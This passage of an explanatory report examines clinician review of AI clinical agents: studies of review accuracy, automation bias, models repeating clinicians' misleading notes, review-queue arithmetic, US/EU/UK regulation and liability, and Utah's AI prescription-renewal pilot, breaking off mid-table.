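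Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, they repeated each scenario with a less experienced doctor and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who worked under the same restrictions. The reviewing doctors had more than five years' experience and didn't know who had conducted each interview.

They approved AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios, sometimes after editing it. Independent doctors then compared the diagnoses before and after the edits:

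| Who conducted the interview | Edits improved the diagnosis | Edits did not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 6.7% | 93.3% (including 21.7% made worse) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Less experienced doctors | 20.0% | 80.0% |

Review improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Automation bias towards AI can't fully explain this, because the reviewers didn't know which notes came from AMIE. A more likely explanation is that AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so edits had fewer chances to improve them and more chances to make them worse. The edits did less damage to the treatment plans.

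The independent doctors rated the reviewers' final decision favourably in only half of the AMIE scenarios. When they didn't, it was usually because the reviewers hadn't edited the note appropriately. So the approval rate can be 93% even when a lot of the reviewing is poor. It is also a poor measure of the error rate, since a reviewer who approved everything would score 100%.

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than conducting a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. An approval system for kidney patients might not achieve the same saving, because AMIE's reviews replaced consultations that doctors would otherwise have conducted, while many of an agent's proposals would concern patients nobody had planned to see that day.

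Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, acknowledge that the study doesn't reproduce existing practice and probably underestimates clinicians' performance. The reviewers were also using an unfamiliar program for fictional patients, so they may have been less careful than usual. The results support review as a way to keep a doctor responsible for the advice, but they are weak evidence that review makes the advice more accurate.

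### When the agent repeats the doctor's opinion

Clinician review catches an agent's mistakes only when the clinician doesn't make the same ones. If each misses 20% of problems independently, together they miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same problems, they still miss 20%.

An agent that reads the doctor's notes is not independent of the doctor. Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one condition, the list came from an expert and included the right answer. In the other, the list omitted the right answer and included next steps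 that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, some of them dangerous.

With the expert's notes, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, though part of that gain must come from copying. With the misleading notes, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

The average loss understates how often the models repeated dangerous next steps. Raters classified each step by the worst harm it could cause. GPT-4o repeated 90.2% of the steps that could cause severe harm and 77.8% of those that could cause death. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 37.7% and 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 31.1% and 11.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the spread between them suggests that newer ones may do better.

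Suppose the invented patient's doctor wrote "diabetic kidney disease, no further tests needed" last year. An agent that reads this note may not propose the urine test for blood. The doctor then sees proposals that agree with her and takes this as confirmation, though the agreement may come from her own note.

Lopez and colleagues tested two remedies. In the three models they tried, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. A majority rule could also discard correct but unusual suggestions, so hospitals would need to check what it removes.

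A simpler approach would be to run the agent twice, first on test results and medication lists alone, then with the doctor's assessment added. If the proposals differ, the card can show both. This takes little computing, but none of the AI Consult studies tried it, and Lopez and colleagues did not test it in live care.

### What happens after the clinician says no

Rejecting a proposal stops one order. Whether it also improves the agent's next proposal depends on what the clinician tells the agent.

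Chen and colleagues, whose study of replayed hospital admissions was described earlier, tested this on 150 errors from three sets of cases. They stopped each case at the AI system's first serious mistake, gave the system different kinds of feedback, and let it continue as new results arrived. In one version, they told the system only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, they told it the problem, the right action and the clinical reason for that action.

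| Outcome | Bare rejection | Correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Original error fixed at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error fixed, and the next decision defensible and free of serious potential harm | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The same correction worked equally well when written as ordinary prose, so clinicians wouldn't need a special form. A sentence such as "she already takes one tablet a day, so halving the dose would leave her on 500 mg" should be far more effective than clicking "reject".

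The new problems are harder to explain, because the corrections themselves seldom introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept relying on corrections that new results had made outdated. Suppose a doctor tells the agent to leave lisinopril at 10 mg because the patient felt faint last week. The advice is right today, but in three months the agent may still treat 10 mg as her limit, even if new results show that the fainting had another cause. A correction should therefore have a review date, like the proposal it replaces.

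Even with a detailed correction, only 39.6% of cases ended with the error fixed, a defensible decision and no new safety problem. The researchers prepared the corrections in advance, so the experiment measured how AI systems respond to good feedback. A busy doctor would first have to notice the error, then find time to write the correction.

### A queue that grows

If each proposal takes m minutes to review and clinicians have H hours a day for review, they can review 60H/m proposals a day. The queue grows whenever more than that arrive.

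Suppose an agent makes 60 proposals a day for a group of clinics. Each takes four minutes to review, and the clinicians have a total of three hours a day for review, so they can review 45 and leave 15. After 20 working days, 300 proposals are waiting, and a new one waits almost seven working days. By the earlier calculation, reviewing a proposed repeat blood test stops being worthwhile after about six days, so this wait is already too long.

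The clinicians can clear the queue by spending three minutes on each proposal instead of four. The table assumes that 5% of proposals are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of the errors in four minutes but only 40% in three. Nobody has measured either catch rate for an agent's orders.

| Arrangement | Reviewed per day | Errors missed per day | Added to the queue per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 proposals, 4 minutes each, 3 hours | 45 | 0.9 | 15 |
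| 60 proposals, 3 minutes each, 3 hours | 60 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 60 proposals, 4 minutes each, 4 hours | 60 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 45 proposals, 4 minutes each, 3 hours | 45 | 0.9 | 0 |

Clinicians miss twice as many errors when they hurry. To an outside observer, hurrying also looks like the best result, because clinicians clear the queue and approve more proposals. Letting unanswered orders go ahead would also clear the queue, but no one would review those orders.

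With an extra hour of clinician time, the hospital could keep all 60 proposals and the slower pace. If it can't spare the hour, the agent should drop some proposals, starting with those least likely to change the patient's care. Urgent proposals should also go first in the queue. The hospital will still need some spare clinician time because proposals won't arrive evenly. If a laboratory releases a weekend's results on Monday morning, the agent could make a day's worth of proposals before lunch.

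### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Personal feedback has the best evidence behind it. Penda's unresolved alerts halved after it introduced coaching and individual rates, while the comparison group's stayed the same. Penda also made the software faster and more reliable at about the same time, so the drop can't all be attributed to coaching. The clinicians who resolved the fewest alerts got worse again towards the end of the study. A hospital that rewards clinicians for accepting more proposals would encourage automation bias. Penda could reasonably push for more acceptance because its staff had checked the red alerts and found most of them sound. In an approval system, feedback should cover the wrong proposals clinicians approve as well as the good ones they reject.

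The queue calculation implies that agents should make fewer proposals, and Penda's early testing suggests that clinicians immediately notice when they get too many alerts. But Penda adjusted its thresholds as it went and didn't run a trial comparing a strict threshold with a loose one.

A hospital could directly measure how often clinicians catch bad recommendations by mixing deliberately wrong cards, like those suggested for usability tests, into the working queue. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. The mammogram experiment used the same idea in a laboratory, but none of these studies tried it in a working clinic or tested whether it makes reviewers more careful. A fixed safety rule would have to block every planted order, even if a clinician signed it.

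The precision of a measured catch rate also depends on the number of planted errors. If a clinician catches 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. Catching 120 of 200 gives the same estimate, but the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. A hospital could therefore estimate a whole department's catch rate fairly well within a few months, but would have little basis for ranking individual doctors.

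Review time is easy to measure and is best used to find approvals that were too quick to be real reviews, such as one made two seconds after the card opens. A longer time doesn't necessarily mean a better review. Doctors in the AMIE study spent slightly longer on AMIE's notes than on the others, probably because the notes were wordier, but their edits to AMIE's notes helped less.

A second human reviewer should catch more errors. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, only 8 of the 50 errors in the first example get through, instead of 20. But the second reviewer may check less carefully after seeing the first signature. Hiding the first decision would help, but would double the work. None of the studies here tested the two-person check that Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues propose, so the case for it still rests mainly on judgement.

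A second AI reviewer would cost much less, but the results so far are mixed. In Penda's clinics, doctors found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where AI Consult's final treatment rating was red and 33.6% of those where it was green. The ratings helped identify errors, but a third of the treatments that the software passed still had a problem. Chen and colleagues found the opposite fault. The language model that scored their cases rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for clinicians. Such a reviewer would send doctors about twice as many warnings as necessary, which can cause alert fatigue.

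Adding explanations is the least convincing remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A doctor who reads a persuasive reason for halving a patient's metformin dose may feel she has checked the order, even though she never looked at the date of the eGFR result.

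## What do regulators require?

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if a professional can check its advice. An agent can probably qualify if it only proposes medication changes, nephrology referrals or diagnostic tests to a doctor and the decisions aren't urgent. An agent that carries out orders by itself or tells patients what to take can't qualify. The EU has no comparable exemption, so even an agent that only makes proposals to doctors would usually be a regulated device there.

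### The exemption in US law

The exemption is binding because it is part of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The text on GovInfo lists four criteria that software must meet. It must not process medical images or signals (Criterion 1), must work with medical information (Criterion 2), and must support or provide recommendations to a health professional (Criterion 3), who must be able to review the basis for them (Criterion 4). FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets these criteria, but it binds neither companies nor FDA.

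The exemption applies to each function separately, so one agent can be partly a device. Booking the hypothetical patient's appointment is administrative work, which the Act also exempts. If the same agent analysed her kidney scans, the FDA would regulate only that analysis, though it could consider how the exempt functions affect the analysis.

The government can also withdraw the exemption from a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. One factor it must consider is whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the advice. An agent that makes proposals faster than doctors can read them would do badly on this factor.

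### Single results and continuous signals

The hypothetical patient's potassium result of 4.7 is medical information, so an agent may read it and still meet Criterion 1. The laboratory software that calculated that number from a chemical reaction is a device. Software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, because FDA treats frequent repeated measurements as a "pattern".

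This distinction is hard to apply to an agent that follows trends, and FDA acknowledges a continuum. Software can be exempt if it interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, which includes creatinine and potassium, and suggests several intravenous fluid options. Software that analyses repeated troponin tests over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device. Two eGFR results taken fourteen months apart are well on the exempt side, but four creatinine results in one day would look more like the troponin example.

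Criterion 2 requires well-understood and accepted sources to support the information's relevance to the patient's care. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation should meet this criterion, since it uses only age, sex and two common laboratory results. A version that added genetic variants with no established link to kidney failure probably wouldn't meet it.

### Options and directives

FDA interprets Criterion 3 to mean that software may offer a professional options but may not give a specific directive. Under the January guidance, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it doesn't plan to enforce the device requirements. Covington points out that FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the law, so this is a weaker protection than the exemption itself. FDA could withdraw it without any action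 by Congress. The agency also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

The metformin card described earlier doesn't need this allowance because it offers two options, halving the dose or repeating the blood test first. If it offered only the dose reduction, the developer would have to argue that no other option was appropriate. That would be hard to defend because the guideline's advice is ungraded and a repeat eGFR could be above 45.

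FDA gives examples close to all three kinds of proposal:

| Proposal | Similar software that is exempt | Similar software under enforcement discretion | Similar software that FDA regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication change | Lists treatment options for kidney failure from a guideline | Recommends one specific antibiotic | Calculates insulin doses for a patient to take |
| Referral | Offers specialist referral as one of several options in prediabetes | Chooses between conservative care and a spine surgeon for chronic back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
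| Diagnostic test | Reminds a doctor that an HbA1c test is due | Recommends one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable | Analyses five consecutive heartbeat intervals and recommends follow-up tests |

None of these examples involves an agent that fills in an order for a doctor to sign. FDA exempts sets of standard orders from which a doctor chooses. A draft order is similar because nothing happens until the doctor acts, but a single completed draft looks more like a directive than a set of options does. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address AI directly and leaves open how FDA will treat AI-generated prescription renewals and referral letters.

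### Urgent advice

Software for time-critical decisions falls outside the exemption. One of FDA's reasons is that automation bias increases under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can therefore avoid enforcement, while one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device. Until January, FDA applied this limit under Criterion 3, and critics objected that the statute doesn't mention time pressure. FDA now applies it under Criterion 4, but according to Covington, the overall approach hasn't changed.

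FDA gives no example about AKI, but it regulates software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke. An alarm that prompts a hospital doctor to treat a sudden rise in creatinine immediately would probably be a device for the same reason. ESTOP-AKI, the score that triggered nephrology visits within six hours in the Chicago trial, probably would be too. A reminder to repeat a creatinine test three months after a patient has recovered from AKI could be exempt.

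The exemption depends on the software's intended use, so a developer can't qualify by labelling each case as urgent or routine after the software is on sale. If a company sells its agent for routine metformin changes but also wants it to advise on stopping the drug in patients who suddenly fall ill, the second function is likely to be a device. The company could instead have the agent refer such patients to a nurse without recommending treatment, although an alert about a dangerous change in a patient's condition may also count as time-critical.

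A company can sell a product that counts as a device once it meets FDA's device requirements, which often include a review before sale. The most common route, called 510(k), requires evidence that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

### Sending the order or advising the patient

The exemption covers recommendations to a health professional. If the agent sends the metformin order to the pharmacy by itself, no professional receives a recommendation, so the exemption doesn't cover that function. Singh and colleagues propose a default under which an order goes ahead if nobody replies in time. This has much the same problem, though FDA hasn't ruled on it.

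Software that gives medical recommendations to patients is also a medical device. The agent could remind the hypothetical patient about Tuesday's appointment, but a message telling her to take one metformin tablet instead of two would be treatment advice.

Software can need FDA device review even when a doctor is involved. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, went through that review even though it bases its insulin instructions on a plan specified by the patient's health professional, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a fixed algorithm sets the insulin dose while a language model handles the conversation, and that FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. The clearance is therefore a precedent for using a language model to explain a dose, but not to choose one.

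In August 2026, FDA began to address agents more directly in a discussion paper on generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA web page that introduces the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The page also leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches the paper discusses.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an FDA paper that rates software on two scales: how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting a set of stroke orders. FDA might test skills such as adjusting doses for kidney function and, for agents, stopping for human confirmation before an irreversible action. A metformin reduction would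 rank higher if the agent carried it out than if it only proposed it.

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, but it sells regulatory services to device companies and has argued for it since 2024. Monitoring would find some problems that no study before sale could, but only after patients had been exposed to them.

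FDA's comment period on regulating generative AI-enabled medical devices closed on 19 October, and patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The director of FDA's digital health centre has said that the goal is formal guidance (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Some lawyers doubt that FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). An agent that prescribes would be a product, which FDA regulates, but it would do the work of doctors, whom states license.

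### Who may prescribe, refer and order tests

FDA clearance doesn't give software the right to prescribe. Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner whom the law licenses to administer it, and state law decides who that is. Doctors qualify everywhere. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can prescribe too, but many states require an agreement with a doctor or limit which drugs they may choose. Pharmacists can often adjust treatment under an agreement with a prescriber. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber if FDA had authorised the software and the state allowed it. (Utah has waived some of its rules for a trial of AI prescription renewals, discussed later.)

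Federal regulations allow a secretary or other agent to prepare a prescription for the practitioner's signature, even for controlled drugs such as opioids, where the rules are strictest. The practitioner remains responsible if the prescription doesn't comply with the law. The "agent" in that rule is a person, but the division of labour is the same when software drafts an order for a clinician to sign.

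Referrals have fewer legal restrictions. Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, generally lets patients see a specialist without a referral, though a nephrology clinic may still require one. Many private plans require a referral from the patient's primary care doctor, so a patient referred by an agent could be billed for the visit even if the referral broke no licensing law.

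US federal law prohibits payments for referrals of patients in Medicare and other federal health programmes, so an AI vendor that took a fee from a nephrology clinic for each referral could be committing a crime. The same law covers payments to promote drugs. According to the US Department of Justice, the health-record company Practice Fusion agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to settle investigations into conduct that included taking payments from an opioid maker to design prescribing alerts. Doctors could not have told from such an alert that a drug company had paid for it.

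Federal laboratory rules require an "authorized person" to request a test, and each state defines who qualifies. Some states let patients order certain tests for themselves. But Medicare generally pays for a test only if the clinician treating the patient orders it and uses the result in the patient's care. Medicare's rule will soon apply to the invented patient, who is 64. If an agent ordered her cystatin C test without a treating clinician's involvement, Medicare could refuse to pay even if the result was useful.

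### Liability for a signed order

A clinician who signs an order takes professional responsibility for it, whether a person or an AI agent drafted it. In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the care she received fell below what a reasonably careful clinician would have provided, and that this injured her. Following the agent's advice isn't a defence by itself, and neither is rejecting it, since a doctor who dismisses a correct warning without a good reason may also have been careless.

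Suppose the invented patient's eGFR has fallen to 28, but a software fault makes the card show the old value of 41. Her doctor signs the order to halve the metformin when she should have stopped it, and the patient develops a dangerous build-up of acid in her blood. She could have claims against three parties:

- **The doctor:** The new result was in the record, and a careful doctor might have checked it.
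- **The hospital:** It is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. It could also be negligent itself, for example if it allowed too little time for review or switched off the recheck before execution.
- **The developer:** The patient could argue that the software was defective or that the company failed to warn about a known fault.

The claim against the developer may be the hardest to win. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law. Most states also let the maker of a drug or medical device meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The developer would argue that the doctor had the chance to catch the error, and this defense gives companies a financial reason to keep requiring a human signature even when the review is poor. Contracts between the hospital and the developer can shift the cost further.

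Premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review, protects device makers from many state-law claims. A 510(k) clearance usually provides much less protection, and an exemption for software provides none.

The agent's log could become evidence for either side. It might show that the doctor opened the details and had a sound reason for her decision, or that she signed two seconds after the card appeared. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI so far, so nobody can confidently predict how a jury would divide the blame.

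### The European Union

The EU's binding Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Such software isn't exempt just because a doctor can review its advice. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA generally exempts warnings about interactions and contraindications if they meet the four criteria, so a feature regulated in the EU can be exempt in the US.

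Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, the second-lowest of four main classes. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Read literally, the rule could put even software that proposes metformin changes in class III, because a wrong dose can occasionally kill. Non-binding EU guidance interprets the rule less strictly, considering how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software affects their care. A notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess even class IIa software before it is sold.

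Under the EU's AI Act, an AI agent that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

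Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a clinician to approve each action beforehand. An agent that changed doses by itself while a doctor watched and could intervene might satisfy it, provided the oversight was effective for that level of risk. The roadmap's approval tier is stricter. The Act has no separate category for agents, although its definition of an AI system covers systems with varying levels of autonomy.

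For medical devices, these high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028. They start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for the uses listed separately in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the duties to these dates in July 2026. The delay doesn't affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly, so developers can't yet be sure which duties they will face in 2028.

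Liability rules will change sooner, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was negligent. Courts may presume some of this when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. National law still decides who may prescribe and whether a doctor was negligent.

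### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Under guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), decision support usually counts as a device when it applies automated reasoning, such as calculating a dose. An agent that proposes metformin changes would probably be a device under both British and EU rules. Only authorised professionals can prescribe under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, so software can prepare a prescription but can't issue one itself.

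The UK has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Its medical device regulations long predate clinical agents and don't specify when a clinician has to approve an agent's action. The MHRA launched a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

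## When could an agent act without approval of each case?

An agent could reasonably act without approval of each case if its task is narrow, mistakes are noticed quickly, and enough reviewed cases show that serious errors are rare. Changing a kidney patient's drugs doesn't meet these conditions yet. The best-known attempt to drop approval is in Utah, where an AI system renews existing prescriptions without altering them. In October 2026, doctors there were still approving every renewal.

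### What a signature costs and what it protects

The simplest argument for dropping approval is that there are too few clinicians to give it. An executive at Intermountain Health, a Utah hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Some of these adults may run out of medicine if they can't use software instead.

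Approval also slows titration, which means changing a dose in steps until it works. If a treatment needs k changes, the patient has to wait i days after each one to see its effect, and each signature takes w days, then

total time = k × (i + w)

A common way to start long-acting insulin is to add 2 units every three days until the morning glucose reaches its target. Going from 10 to 40 units takes 15 changes, or 45 days. If a clinician takes three more days to approve each change, it takes 90 days. The invented patient's lisinopril needs only two changes, from 10 mg to 20 mg and then to 40 mg, so the same delay would add six days to a process that already takes at least a month or two. Delay is therefore a strong reason to let an agent adjust insulin without approval of each change, but a weak reason to let it adjust her lisinopril that way unless approvals take weeks.

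The first objection to letting an agent act without approval is that the doctor who signs may know something the agent can't see. The second is that a small test can miss a rare harm entirely, so it can't show that the harm is rare. The third is accountability. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that clinicians remain liable for their decisions while AI companies try to avoid the same responsibility.

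### How the Utah pilot works

Utah lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend state rules for companies that want to test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* does this for Doctronic, a telehealth company. Although the title says "Draft", the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension, and either the office or the company can end it at any time. Utah can't waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

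A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software then checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers raise no concern, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. Pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

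The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs and excludes controlled substances. According to the state's memo, the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The claim about monitoring is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes lisinopril, metformin, furosemide and spironolactone. Doctors normally monitor potassium in patients who take spironolactone or lisinopril.

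The invented patient could ask to renew her metformin at 1,000 mg twice daily. Her pharmacy record would show that she collects it regularly but not that her eGFR has fallen to 41. If she didn't know about the result, or didn't mention it, she could get another 90 days at about twice the advised dose. She could also renew a prescription for ibuprofen, which is on the list too. The memo lists creatinine and a new CKD diagnosis among the facts that pharmacy records don't reliably show, and acknowledges that such facts matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

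The state argues in its defence that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with limited review, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. Ordinary practice is a fair standard of comparison, but the memo concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember her, which an online exchange can't reproduce.

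### 250 patients, or 250 renewals per drug class?

The agreement reduces review in three phases:

| Phase | Who is in it | When doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, in every case |
| 3 | Everyone later | Afterwards, in a monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) report that in Phase 1 doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would total 2,250 across the agreement's nine classes. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total, and it should take precedence over the press reports. The AI office can amend these terms in writing, but neither its May memo nor the state's April letter to the medical board mentions a count for each class.

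Phase 2 has a similar discrepancy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires a review of all of them.

Phase 1 doesn't end automatically at 250 patients, because the state also wants to see consistent safety first. The agreement names the measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

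### The medical board's demand

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April, it called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued mainly that each refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

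The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already meets the standard of care because a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes out. It also says that medical professionals vetted the plan before launch and that the AI office can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. This is a good reason not to stop Phase 1, but it doesn't justify Phases 2 and 3, in which the patient may get the drug before any doctor looks at the case.

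Two weeks later, the memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and requiring blood tests and doctor's visits for some other drugs. A patient taking the diuretic chlorthalidone, for example, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of her first refill and a visit at about day 90. The memo proposed no such conditions for lisinopril, spironolactone or metformin. It also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth visit, but patients could decline both. Making this compulsory would shut out some of the people with no regular doctor, whom the pilot is supposed to help.

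Responsibility for mistakes was also unclear. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated terms among the improvements to the pilot. A prescriber's name on a prescription normally suggests that the prescriber made a decision, but the agreement protects some clinicians from state discipline if their only role is to be the named prescriber on the AI's renewals and they never deal with the patient. Injured patients can still sue.

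The patient's doctor may not know about the renewal either. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although the renewal appears in Surescripts.

### 91% or 97%?

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, while Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reports 97%.

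Both figures are right. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the other 9%, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. For 1,000 requests, the results would look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
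| AI recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| AI passes the case on, doctor agrees | 193 |
| AI passes the case on, doctor finds this too cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure is the better guide to what would happen if doctors stopped approving renewals in advance. Without that check, 65 of these 1,000 patients would get a renewal that the first doctor would have held back. The 97% figure also includes second opinions, which could only raise the agreement rate because the second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned.

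Neither figure shows whether the renewals were safe. The doctors judged them on information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's low eGFR, the AI and both doctors could agree and all be wrong. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small without giving its size.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status update, in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, gives less reason for confidence than the percentages do. About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But outside testers had found possible ways to misuse the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

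### Utah's newer pilots

Doctors still had to approve every Doctronic renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Utah nevertheless announced three pilots with other companies on 5 October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises, and Nolla Health will go further by choosing and prescribing topical acne treatments, including first prescriptions.

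Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Nolla's sets pass marks for the AI. Two doctors review each prescription in the first phase. To advance, the AI must agree with its reviewers at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't have the drug. Doctronic would fail the 95% test if only the first doctor's judgement counted, but would pass if agreement with either doctor were enough. Any hospital that sets such a threshold needs to decide beforehand how to count cases where its reviewers disagree.

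### What 250 reviews can prove

Suppose doctors review n cases and find no serious errors. The highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 250, p is 1.19%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, 1.2%. So 250 cases without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of one in 84. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious errors in 250 cases. Adding the 1,000 patients from Phase 2 would lower the limit to 0.24%, or about 1 in 420.

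Assessing rarer harms requires far more cases. The last column below assumes that reviewers notice only 60% of serious errors, as in earlier examples.

| Serious error rate to rule out | Cases needed, if reviewers notice every error | Cases needed, if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
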